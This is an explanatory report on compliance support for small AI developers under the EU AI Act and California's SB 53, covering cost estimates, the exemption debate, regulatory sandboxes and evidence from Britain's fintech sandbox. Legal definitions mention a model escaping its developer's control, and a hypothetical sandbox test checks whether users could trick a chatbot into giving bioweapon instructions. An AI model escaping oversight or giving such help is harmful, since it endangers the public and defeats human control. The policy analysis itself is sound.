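# Helping small AI developers comply with safety rules: sandboxes, public compute, templates and shared evaluation

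## Why safety rules cost small developers more, and the alternatives to exempting them

Laws on catastrophic AI risk require developers of highly capable AI models to assess whether their models could contribute to large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Depending on the law, developers must also reduce the risk, keep the model secure and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Union's requirements have applied since August 2025, and California passed its own law a month later. Much of the work costs about the same whether a developer employs fifty people or five thousand, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's budget.

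Legislators can exempt small firms from safety rules, or they can keep the rules and make them cheaper to follow through compliance support. A regulator can explain the rules or supervise a trial, an official template can shorten the paperwork, the state can pay for computing time, and several firms can share an outside tester. The choice between exemption and support matters more in AI than in most areas of regulation, because the harm a model can do depends on its capabilities and hardly at all on how many people its developer employs.

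### Who counts as small, and who owes which duty

EU law classifies firms by their number of staff and their finances, while California law starts with the computing power used to train a model and then considers the firm's revenue. Computing power is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs during training.

| Category | Limits |
|---|---|
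| Small or medium-sized enterprise, SME (EU) | Fewer than 250 staff, and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million; start-ups included |
| Small mid-cap, SMC (EU) | Too big for an SME, but fewer than 750 staff, and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million |
| Provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk (EU) | Any firm, of whatever size, whose model falls in this class; the law presumes that it does above 10^25 FLOP |
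| Frontier developer (California) | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer (California) | The same, with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, affiliates included |

The SME and SMC limits come from two European Commission recommendations, of 2003 and 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added both categories to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in July 2026. The Act's catastrophic-risk duties depend on the model rather than on the size of its provider. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission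 that supervises these models; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. An SME with such a model owes all four duties, but few firms of any size have one. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, on the explanatory website artificialintelligenceact.eu, put the number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide, and only they need the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

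California treats the two tiers differently. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish employees who warn of it. They must also publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

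A large frontier developer must do much more. It must write, publish and comply with a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties to check this work, and how it secures unreleased models. Its report on each model must summarise the risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

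None of the items in the smaller developer's report concerns catastrophic risk. California therefore requires developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report a disaster, but not to assess the risk of one beforehand. This partial exemption grew during the bill's passage. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, limited the framework requirement to large developers and removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

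Being small in any of these senses is a poor guide to how much a firm can spend. A start-up with 200 employees, a billion euros from investors and almost no sales is an SME, because investment does not count as turnover, unless a bigger company owns enough of it that EU rules add the two firms' figures together. If the same start-up trains a model using more than 10^26 operations, it falls in California's lighter tier. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in the legal working paper *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that training at that scale cost roughly $100 million when regulators first considered the threshold in 2023, and conclude that a firm able to pay for it "will necessarily be well-capitalized". They also point out that the cost of crossing any such threshold keeps falling as computing gets cheaper. Small developers that cross it in the future may therefore have less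 money than those that do so today.

### Where the money goes

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with a safety rule costs every developer 2 million a year. A developer with a yearly budget of 20 million would spend 10% of it on compliance, 500 times the 0.02% share spent by a developer with a budget of 10 billion.

Real duties combine fixed and proportional costs. If a duty costs a fixed amount F plus a proportion v of the developer's budget B, its burden as a share of that budget is F/B + v. Since v is the same for every developer and F/B shrinks as the budget grows, the rule favours big firms only through F. A support measure therefore helps a small firm most when it reduces F.

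Compliance costs have several parts, and the support measures target different ones. A firm must first learn what the law requires, which mostly takes lawyers' hours and causes delay while the requirements are unclear. Regulators' guidance is meant to help with this, as are regulatory sandboxes, time-limited programmes in which a firm develops or tests an AI system (the product built on a model) under a regulator's supervision. The firm must then write the documents, and templates such as the Model Documentation Form in the EU's Code of Practice help with that. Running the tests takes specialists and computing time. Public compute, which is computing capacity that the state pays for and allocates by rules and not by price alone, can supply the computing time, but the firm must still find the specialists.

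The fourth part is independent review, in which an outside body tests the model or audits the developer for a fee. Developers can split that cost by sharing an evaluator or a set of tests. The fifth part is securing the model, above all preventing theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Security costs are hard to reduce with the usual support measures, because no template or helpdesk makes a data centre more difficult to break into. A public computing centre could give small developers a well-guarded place to train if it were designed for that, and it is fair to ask this of CalCompute, the public cluster that SB 53 envisages. Otherwise, support measures barely reduce security costs, which may be a large part of the cost of compliance.

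### What the published estimates say

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) tried to estimate what most of this costs. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, and its memo recommends tougher requirements than those then under negotiation. The estimates cover an early draft, the European Parliament's Article 28b, which never became law in that form.

The study assumed that internal tests would take five extra full-time staff three months at San Francisco salaries, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in training compute. For outside evaluation, it budgeted for experts at $3,000 a day for ten days a month, €30,000 in flat fees and some of the developer's staff time. It also assumed a 10% chance that the smallest model would fail and need a second evaluation, rising to 90% for the largest. The documentation figure came from the Commission's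 2021 impact assessment, and most of it pays for a quality management system, the internal procedures a firm uses to show that it follows the rules.

| Training compute | Investment in the model | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.34% |
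| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1,414,000 | 0.07% |

(The totals, and the middle figure for internal tests, follow by arithmetic from the memo's assumptions.)

Investment grows about 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the cost of compliance grows by about 70%. The Future Society largely assumed this fixed-cost pattern, because it chose to hold the documentation cost constant. The memo calls these costs negligible, which seems right for the biggest developers.

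These estimates may be too low for a small entrant, for three reasons. First, the memo divides the cost of compliance by a large total, which assumes that the developer buys all its chips outright and pays a year of wages. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) put the cost of training a 10^25 FLOP model at tens of millions of euros. If training cost €30 million, for example, the same €981,000 would be a little over 3% of that, not 0.42%. Second, the memo counts only what a developer would spend on top of its existing testing team, which every company it considered had but a newcomer lacks. Third, it leaves out the cost of securing the model. Some assumptions have the opposite effect (the memo puts San Francisco salaries at two or three times European ones), but they don't obviously make up for the missing security costs.

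The table also shows that some kinds of support can save developers only a limited amount. A template that eliminated the whole documentation cost would save the developer of a 10^24 FLOP model about 0.6% of its investment. That would be useful, but it seems unlikely to determine whether anyone founds a company.

A second estimate comes from a critic of this kind of law, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. He gave leading language models the text of New York's RAISE bill, a proposal on frontier models that then included regular third-party audits, and asked how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At an assumed $150 an hour, first-year staff time would cost between $160,000 and $420,000.

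This method is weak. A language model has no data on what it costs to comply with an untried law, and the spread of the answers suggests this. In an earlier exercise for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart compared three models' estimates with the official one for a proposed federal AI reporting rule. The official estimate for the first year was 333 hours, and the models gave 280, 380 and 1,140. Rinehart took the exercise as a whole as a sign that official estimates are systematically too low, but two of the three models were close to the official first-year figure.

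A group that wanted stricter rules and a writer who opposed them both put the cost of paperwork and testing for a developer near the frontier between a few hundred thousand and a million or so. Neither figure is a record of what any developer has actually spent, and neither includes the cost of security.

### Does compliance cost keep firms out?

How much a burden of 1% or 3% matters depends on how entrants respond to it. Some of the best evidence comes from another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU enacted in 2016 and which took effect in 2018. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of the available apps to the law, and found that the entry of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it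 took effect. They then modeled user demand and developers' entry decisions to compare the long-run market with and without the GDPR. In the model, the GDPR reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third.

The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that entry of new apps fell by 47% after the law, and the number of new apps that went on to succeed fell by more than 40%. The law therefore seems to have deterred future successes nearly as often as failures, which makes sense if developers can't tell beforehand which of their apps will succeed. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the law's effect from other changes in the market. But the researchers also surveyed 650 German app developers and report that the law made development slower and more expensive, which ties the drop to compliance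 cost.

This does not carry over very far to the catastrophic-risk duties themselves in frontier AI. One person can write an app in a few weeks, so a few thousand euros of legal work may exceed all its other costs combined. A developer training a model with close to 10^25 FLOP has already secured tens of millions for training, and the main costs of entry are chips and researchers. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued similarly in comments on a draft of California's expert report on frontier AI that concern about lost innovation should carry more weight where many start-ups are experimenting, and less where a few large firms with steady investment build the models.

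The app evidence fits firms that build products on other companies' models much better, and most European complaints about the AI Act come from these firms. ACT, a trade association of small technology firms, recalls in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that its members found the obligations "disproportionate for small companies". Those obligations are the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which govern sensitive uses of AI and are separate from the duties in Article 55.

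Two things could make the GDPR result more relevant at the frontier than the percentages suggest. First, expertise may be scarcer than money. If few people know how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, a newcomer may be unable to hire them at any price it can afford. Second, if the price of training a model to a given threshold keeps falling while the cost of the duties stays the same, F/B will rise each year for the smallest firm above the threshold.

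### The case for exempting and the case for supporting

Supporters of exemption argue that small firms rarely build dangerous models, so the public loses little by exempting them. SB 53's findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is well above the revenue line, backed the bill in a letter that appears in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis prepared for the Assembly's vote. Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which "are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". An exemption is also cheap to run, since it needs no staff, computers or grants, and it relieves the small firm of all of F at once.

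Opponents dispute the link between a developer's size and the danger of its models. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, CCIA and TechNet, wrote that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size". Their members include some of the largest technology companies, which have an interest in not being the only ones regulated, but the groups also cited independent support from the expert working group that Governor Newsom had convened. It warned that "many small entities can develop hugely influential and potentially risky foundation models" and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. The legislature partly conceded the point in another of SB 53's findings, which says that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

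The opponents seem to have the stronger argument here, at least for firms above the compute threshold. Anthropic's argument works well for companies that train small models, but the compute threshold already exempts them. The revenue test adds relief only for firms that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and those firms have shown that they can build a powerful model.

The EU institutions, at least on paper, favour supporting small developers over exempting them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal behind the 2026 amendments, accepted that the compliance burden falls disproportionately on SMEs and small mid-caps. It promised to cut that burden "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights", and projected savings of €297 million to €433 million across businesses and public bodies. The final text from the European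 Parliament and Council calls for "targeted support" and extends several measures from SMEs to small mid-caps, so that a firm does not lose all its help when it reaches 250 employees. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a German foundation's study based on 15 interviews and a workshop, likewise seeks to simplify the rules "without weakening the protective purpose of the law".

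These promises need checking one measure at a time, because the same law can both help firms comply and relax their duties. The AI Act used to require firms to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. The Omnibus changed this, partly because the old duty burdened smaller enterprises, and now firms of every size must only take measures to support that understanding. The duty has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the change shows how easily simplification can alter the substance of a rule.

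O'Keefe and Frazier suggest lowering the cost by having AI do the compliance work. They expect future AI agents to run safety evaluations, draft transparency reports, watch for incidents and correspond with regulators, at a fraction of the price of human staff. The agents could not do physical tasks, such as guarding a data centre. Their more original proposal is the "automatability trigger", a clause under which a regulation takes effect only once AI tools can largely automate compliance with it. This would reduce F for small firms without any public spending. It would also exempt the whole industry until those tools existed, even if dangerous capabilities arrived first.

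Any support measure should be judged by whether it helps new firms enter and whether it leaves the catastrophic-risk duty intact. Helping entry means that somebody trains and releases a model who otherwise would not have. Leaving the duty intact means that the same models still need the same tests, security and incident reports. An exemption may help firms enter, but it works by lifting that duty from some models. A template or a helpdesk can leave the duty intact and still do nothing for entry, if the cost it removes was not what kept firms out.

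## The EU's AI regulatory sandboxes and priority access for small firms

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027. A firm that enters one agrees a plan with a public authority at the start, and at the end it receives a record of what it did. Sandboxes mainly address the first of the compliance costs described above, the cost of finding out what the law requires.

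Article 57 of the Act establishes the sandboxes and sets out their legal effect; ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* gives the text as amended by the 2026 Omnibus. Article 58 lists what the Commission's detailed rules must guarantee. The Commission adopted those rules on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487. The Norwegian legal tracker Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces the regulation's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose and how it is meant to work. Article 62 of the Act adds help for small firms, including priority access to the sandboxes, a channel for non-binding advice and a single information platform.

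The draft that the Commission circulated eleven months earlier, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), sets out the procedure step by step. The Commission changed several points before adoption, so the draft is good evidence of the final law only where the adopted recitals or later reporting agree with it, as they do on most of the main steps.

### One firm's route through a sandbox

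Suppose a start-up with 30 employees has written software that ranks job applications. Recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, which makes the software a high-risk system. Before selling it, the firm must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of some kinds of system do this themselves, while providers of other kinds must hire a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state.

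Under the draft, any public or private provider could apply as long as its system was not yet on the market or was about to be substantially modified. According to *ΕΕ*, from the Greek business site newmoney, the adopted regulation has the same condition. The start-up may also apply jointly with a customer, such as an employer willing to try the software.

Eligible firms then compete for places. The draft told authorities to weigh at least five things:

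- whether the project faces a regulatory or practical problem that calls for a sandbox;
- how much the authority and the wider sector would learn from it;
- its contribution to the public interest and to EU policy;
- its maturity and economic viability;
- how innovative the system is.

The adopted recitals keep most of this list and add some detail. According to Europalov, a system can count as innovative for new safety or compliance measures as well as for new technology, and authorities may accept only as many firms as their staff can handle. Authorities may add their own criteria only if they are reasonable, proportionate and justified.

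These criteria favour firms with an unresolved legal question. Our start-up has a good case if it doesn't know how the Act's requirements apply to software that keeps learning from each employer's decisions, because the answer will help other firms too. Its case is much weaker if it understands the requirements but can't afford to meet them, since the recitals say that participation should focus on issues that may raise legal uncertainty.

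The authority must decide within three months of the application. This limit appears in the European Commission's *Article 58*, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. A rejected applicant can appeal. According to the recitals, the appeal procedure should include a right to be heard, access to the file and a duty on the authority to give reasons.

If the authority accepts the start-up, they negotiate a sandbox plan. In the European Commission's draft, the plan had to set out the project's objectives, activities, end date and the legal requirements it would examine. It also had to say whether the system would process personal data and, where the risks called for it, how the firm would manage and report serious incidents. To simplify the procedure, the Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), made the plan for any testing on real job applicants part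 of the sandbox plan.

Testing then begins under the authority's supervision. The authority advises on what the law requires, helps identify risks and checks whether the firm's countermeasures work. Because job applications contain personal data, the data protection authority must also take part. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that a sandbox can be physical, digital or a mixture of the two, so the start-up may never need to visit a laboratory. The law sets no standard length, but the period must suit the complexity of the project, and the authority can extend it.

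At the end, the start-up can ask for written proof of the activities it successfully completed. The authority must also give it an exit report covering the activities, results and lessons. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver this report, which had to explain which regulatory issues the project had examined and how the parties had resolved them, and record any serious incidents. Other firms can read the full report only if both the participant and the authority agree to publish it.

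Three months for a decision and two for the exit report would add five months to the time spent on negotiation and testing. That matters to a young company spending investors' money with no sales. A small firm would sensibly apply only if the legal question was serious enough to delay the product anyway.

### Who goes first and who pays

SMEs receive priority if they meet the eligibility and selection criteria and have a registered office or branch in the EU. They also take part for free, except for exceptional costs. The draft defined these as costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. The authority must warn the firm about them in advance, and the adopted recitals call for an invoice detailed enough to show how the authority calculated them.

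Everyone else can be charged a fee. In the draft, this fee was "proportionate to the costs incurred", while Europalov's text of the adopted recitals allows fees equal to the actual cost of the services. According to newmoney, firms from outside the EU must pay and appoint a representative in the EU who takes responsibility for them.

| Participant | Priority | Price |
|---|---|---|
| SME or start-up with an office or branch in the EU | Yes, in national sandboxes and any run by the AI Office | Free, apart from exceptional costs |
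| Small mid-cap (SMC) | Only in a sandbox run by the AI Office | Up to the actual cost |
| Larger firm | No | Up to the actual cost |
| Firm with no office or branch in the EU | No | A fee, plus an authorised representative |
| Public authority | No | Same terms as an SME |

A firm that outgrows SME status therefore loses both its priority in national sandboxes and its right to participate for free. The Omnibus was meant to prevent this kind of sudden loss. The loss may not matter much if the fees are low, but neither the draft nor the recitals give an amount.

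Free participation covers the authority's guidance and supervision. The start-up still pays its own engineers and lawyers for their time on the project. It may also have to pay for computing or laboratory time, because the recitals only encourage authorities to offer testing facilities or refer firms to them. The recitals also distinguish the authority's public functions, such as advice and supervision, from services of an economic nature, which remain subject to the EU's state aid rules. An authority would have to check those rules before giving firms something they would otherwise buy commercially.

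The number of places also limits how much priority access helps small firms. Priority puts them ahead of large firms, but if a hundred small firms applied for ten places, ninety would still get no supervised trial. Firms without a place can use the single online interface that Article 57 requires the Commission to run, where they can find information about the sandboxes, ask authorities questions and request non-binding guidance. This interface may reach many more firms than the sandboxes do.

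### What taking part changes in law

Article 57 requires authorities to use the discretion they already have, within the limits of the law, to support innovation. It gives them no power to waive the Act's requirements, although the German magazine article *Regulatory Sandbox* describes the sandboxes as allowing targeted and temporary relief from some compliance requirements, such as documentation duties.

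Other European sandboxes may be more permissive. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, the member states agreed a recommendation in December 2026 on regulatory sandboxes of every kind, which can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The legal scholar Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, calls the Commission proposal behind the recommendation "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". The recommendation is not binding and does not change Article 57.

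The main legal benefit of a sandbox is protection from fines. The authorities cannot fine a firm for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Three features of the text on ai-act-law.eu narrow this protection.

The protection from fines covers other laws only where the authority responsible for them actively took part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. For our start-up, the obvious danger is a fine under data protection law, so it should make sure that the data protection authority takes part in this way and doesn't just receive copies of the documents. The draft added that participants remain responsible for complying with any EU law that the sandbox does not supervise.

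The second limit may be a drafting accident. The sentence on liability refers to "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. A firm that joins to rework a product it already sells is a provider, so the wording doesn't guarantee it protection from fines, though a court might well decide that it is protected.

The third is that the firm may have had little to fear from the AI Act anyway. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to testing and developing a system before it goes on the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. A start-up that tries its software on old, anonymised applications in its own office does not risk a penalty under the Act, so the protection becomes valuable once real applicants are involved.

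The sandbox's protection also covers only fines. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant and the law entitles her to compensation, the firm must pay, as it would outside the sandbox. Authorities keep their powers to supervise the firm and order corrections. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the risk must be mitigated. If no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can suspend the testing or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must then inform the AI Office. The draft also let authorities suspend a project when the firm breached the sandbox plan.

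When a firm leaves the sandbox, notified bodies and market surveillance authorities (the national bodies that police products on sale) must take its exit report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent". The report does not give the firm a presumption of conformity, which in EU product law means that authorities must treat a product as compliant unless they can show otherwise. A manufacturer usually gets that presumption by following an official European standard. The recitals also state that the report is not an approval to sell the system.

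This could save the start-up some time, because an assessor who can see how an authority tested the software has less to work out from scratch. How much time it saves depends on the assessor, who can still reach a different conclusion. The firm therefore gets informed advice and a useful document, but no certainty of approval. The assessor's freedom to disagree also gives the public some protection, because a mistake made in the sandbox does not automatically lead to permission to sell the software.

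### How many sandboxes exist

The original deadline for national sandboxes was 2 August 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed it by a year. In summer 2025 only Spain had a fully working AI sandbox, according to a count by the European Parliament's research service reported in the magazine *Regulatory Sandbox*. Five other member states were preparing one, and sixteen had announced no official plans. The magazine took these figures from a privacy blog that had read the original briefing, and they leave five of the 27 member states unaccounted for. They are also well over a year old, and some of the sixteen have probably started since. Still, a count with one country far ahead of the rest is consistent with the legislators' decision to postpone.

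A government can set up a sandbox jointly with other countries, or join an existing one that gives its firms equivalent coverage, instead of building its own. This seems the realistic choice for a small state, which would otherwise have to assemble a team of specialists for a handful of applicants a year.

Despite the postponement, the new timetable treats some small firms better than the old one. The Act's requirements for sensitive uses such as recruitment were also due to apply from 2 August 2026, so a country that opened its sandbox on the last permitted day would have started offering help only when the requirements took effect. The Omnibus moved those requirements to 2 December 2027, four months after the new sandbox deadline. But if our start-up applied on 2 August 2027 and the authority took its full three months to respond, it would get an answer one month before the rules applied,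 too late to do much testing. Developers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028, which would give them time to complete a whole project.

Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, groups the difficulties facing the sandboxes under capacity, coordination and attractiveness to providers. Regulatory sandboxes come from financial technology, where they are now common around the world. Ahern points out that the AI Act is a new setting for them because it covers a broad range of risks. While a financial regulator runs a sandbox for an industry it already knows, an AI authority may have to advise one applicant on recruitment software, the next on a medical scanner and a third on a power grid control system.

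The law deals with capacity mostly by requiring that it be provided. Under Article 57, member states must give the authorities sufficient resources, and under Article 58, the sandboxes must keep up with demand. These requirements are hard to reconcile with the recitals, which let authorities consider their limited resources when choosing participants and focus on a few sectors for a period. A government that underfunds its sandbox can keep the queue short by admitting few firms, and a start-up may find that its country's sandbox is not focusing on its sector that year.

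### The risk that firms choose the most lenient authority

A start-up can apply to a sandbox outside its home country, because sandboxes are open to any provider that meets the criteria. Article 58 requires every member state to give participation in another state's sandbox the same legal effect as participation in its own. Authorities' resources are uneven across the Union, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the concern that firms will choose the less stringent sandboxes.

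Mutual recognition gives firms a reason to choose a lenient country's sandbox, because assessors in all 27 countries must take its exit report positively into account. Protection from fines adds to this incentive, since a firm that follows undemanding guidance in good faith is as safe from a fine as one that follows strict guidance. The leniency may not be deliberate, because an authority with two overworked specialists will ask fewer difficult questions than one with twenty.

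The Commission wants the sandboxes to work alike, so the regulation sets common selection criteria for all of them. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states coordinate how they apply the Act, can also adopt templates for the documents. The Commission tightened the wording on these templates before adoption. Under the draft, authorities were to "take into account" the Board's templates. The adopted recitals in Europalov say that authorities should apply the templates, and may adjust them only in clearly defined cases where this is strictly necessary and duly justified.

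Common forms should stop a country from attracting firms with an easier application or a less detailed exit report, but they can't make two officials equally demanding. Officials have to judge whether our start-up's software treats older applicants fairly enough, and a lenient official can record a weak test on the same template that a strict one uses for a thorough test.

Lenient authorities may also be hard to detect. Each authority must publish its annual report, or at least an abstract of it, but the individual exit reports would show much more clearly how thorough it had been. Under Article 57, the Commission and the Board can see exit reports only if the provider agrees, and a firm that was treated leniently has no reason to agree. The recitals provide for an evaluation of the sandboxes, possibly by an independent body, which could fill this gap if firms let the evaluator see the files.

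For now, the best safeguard against a race to the bottom is probably that exit reports carry no presumption of conformity. As long as a notified body or a market surveillance authority can disagree with an exit report, a firm gains little from a generous one. But this also makes sandboxes less attractive, because a start-up may spend most of a year in one and still face the whole conformity assessment. If the EU made exit reports binding to attract more firms, those firms would have much more to gain from choosing a generous authority, and the EU would need far stronger checks on the authorities than common templates.

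### Whether a small developer of a high-capability model gets any help

The example so far has been a firm with a recruitment product, but the catastrophic-risk duties in Article 55 apply to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Suppose a second start-up, with 150 employees and a large sum from investors, has trained such a model and wants help with those duties.

A national sandbox is the wrong place for an AI model on its own. The Act defines a sandbox as a framework for providers of AI systems (quoted in *From Blueprint to Reality*, by the Brussels research institute FARI), and Article 57 refers to systems throughout. A trained model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Model providers also answer to the AI Office rather than to national authorities.

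The start-up could add a chat interface and apply with the resulting product to the new sandbox that the Omnibus allows the AI Office to set up for systems covered by Article 75(1). The recitals of the European Parliament and Council's regulation describe two groups of such systems: those built on a general-purpose model by the model's own provider or another company in the same undertaking, and those that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Member states remain responsible for supervision in certain cases, particularly where a specialised sectoral authority is in charge.

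Because few small firms run a very large platform, priority for SMEs and small mid-caps in the AI Office's sandbox will mainly benefit small developers that build products on their own general-purpose models. The recruitment start-up would not qualify for the sandbox if it had built its software on another company's model. The model developer would qualify, and as an SME it would also be entitled to priority, however much its investors had provided.

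Once in a sandbox, a small developer could probably ask about Article 55. Article 57 requires the authority to give guidance on "how to fulfil the requirements and obligations set out in this Regulation", which include the duties of model providers as well as the rules for high-risk systems. In the draft, the sandbox plan listed the parts of the Act that the project would examine, and nothing there prevented the parties from adding Article 55. The AI Office would also be an unusually good adviser because it enforces that article.

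If the AI Office and the start-up tested whether users could trick the chat product into giving instructions for a biological weapon, the results would also be relevant to evaluating the model. Such a project would fit the wording of Article 57, which covers risks to health and safety.

The legal benefits suit a model provider much less well. The exit report helps in conformity assessment and market surveillance, which are procedures for systems. A model provider does not undergo a conformity assessment under Article 55, so the duty to take the report positively into account does not help it there. A sandbox also ends before the system goes on the market, while incident reporting and much of the work on risk continue for as long as people use the model. The start-up would still have to pay for its own evaluators and for protecting its weights.

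It is unclear whether the protection from fines would extend to Article 55. Read literally, it covers "infringements of this Regulation", which would include infringements of that article. But it refers to "administrative fines", the Act's term for penalties under national rules, while Article 101, under which the Commission penalises model providers, refers to "fines". The sandbox scheme also concerns AI systems rather than models. The question may matter little in practice, because the AI Office would be unlikely to seek a fine against a firm for following the Office's own advice in good faith.

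A small developer of a systemic-risk model might get informal advice on its catastrophic-risk duties and perhaps some shared testing, but the duties and nearly all of their cost would remain. Even the advice depends on a sandbox that the AI Office may set up but need not. Until it does, the developer could try a national sandbox, since any provider within the scope of the Act may apply, according to the recitals. But if its chat product falls under Article 75(1), the national authority would be giving advice on a system that the AI Office supervises.

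## What sandboxes have done for the firms that entered them

Most of the sandboxes that the AI Act requires are too new to have a track record. Financial regulators have used sandboxes for a decade, and economists have closely studied the first, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016. Spain was the first EU country to run an AI sandbox, and it has used its first round to produce a set of compliance guides.

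### How the British sandbox chose and tested firms

A company that wants to sell financial services in Britain usually needs the FCA's authorisation first. Investors therefore hesitate to fund products from fintech (financial technology) start-ups that the regulator may not allow. The FCA set up its sandbox partly to reduce that uncertainty. Each participant received a restricted authorisation and tried its product on a limited number of customers for six months. A case officer helped it design the test, explained which rules applied and guided it through the paperwork. At the end the firm submitted a report and often applied for full authorisation.

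The FCA admitted the first cohort to its sandbox in November 2016 and the fifth in April 2019. The five cohorts had 118 places, which went to 111 different firms because a few took part more than once. To get in, a firm had to offer a genuine innovation that would benefit British consumers, have a well-developed test plan and need the regulator's help.

These criteria make the participants' later success hard to interpret. If the FCA was any good at picking firms, its participants would have raised more money than the average start-up even without the sandbox's help. Any study of a sandbox has to account for this selection bias.

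### Evidence that taking part brings in money

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses a commercial database of investment deals to track how much capital participants raised each quarter from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. It excludes firms with incomplete records and big companies that had also taken part, such as Lloyds and HSBC, leaving 56 firms.

To deal with selection bias, they compared participants with each other. The FCA had picked all 56, so all had passed the same filter, but they entered at different dates. The researchers could therefore set a firm from the first cohort, during 2017, against one that the FCA would admit only in 2018. In simplified form, they estimated this equation:

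y = β × A + firm effect + quarter effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of one plus the capital that a firm raised in a quarter, and A is 0 before the firm enters the sandbox and 1 afterwards. The firm effect accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as the founder's talent, and the quarter effect accounts for changes that affect all firms at once, such as a boom in fintech investment. β is the change in a firm's fundraising after entry, compared with firms still waiting to get in.

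Firms raised an estimated 15% more capital after entering the sandbox, or about $700,000 at the average deal size. Their chance of raising any capital in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half of the 6.1% average. Over two years, that would mean roughly one more quarter with a funding deal for every four firms. A comparison of 54 participants with 158 firms that never entered, matched on age, location, industry, business status and the chief executive's gender, gave a similar estimate of 15.1% more capital raised.

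A typical firm probably gained much less than $700,000, because a few very large deals pull the average up. The average deal was $4.7 million, with a standard deviation of $27.5 million. The 15% estimate depends on whether amounts are counted in dollars or in millions, because it uses the logarithm of one plus the amount and firms raise nothing in most quarters. The researchers got similar results from statistical models designed for data with many zeros, which gives the estimate some support, although those models could not include the firm and quarter effects.

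Comparing early with late entrants is a good way to check whether the FCA simply picked better firms, but it is less good at ruling out the effect of timing. A start-up applies when it has a product almost ready to test, which may also be when it looks for investors. The researchers found no sign that firms were already raising more before they entered, but they would also have found none if firms had planned their sandbox test and funding round for the same six months.

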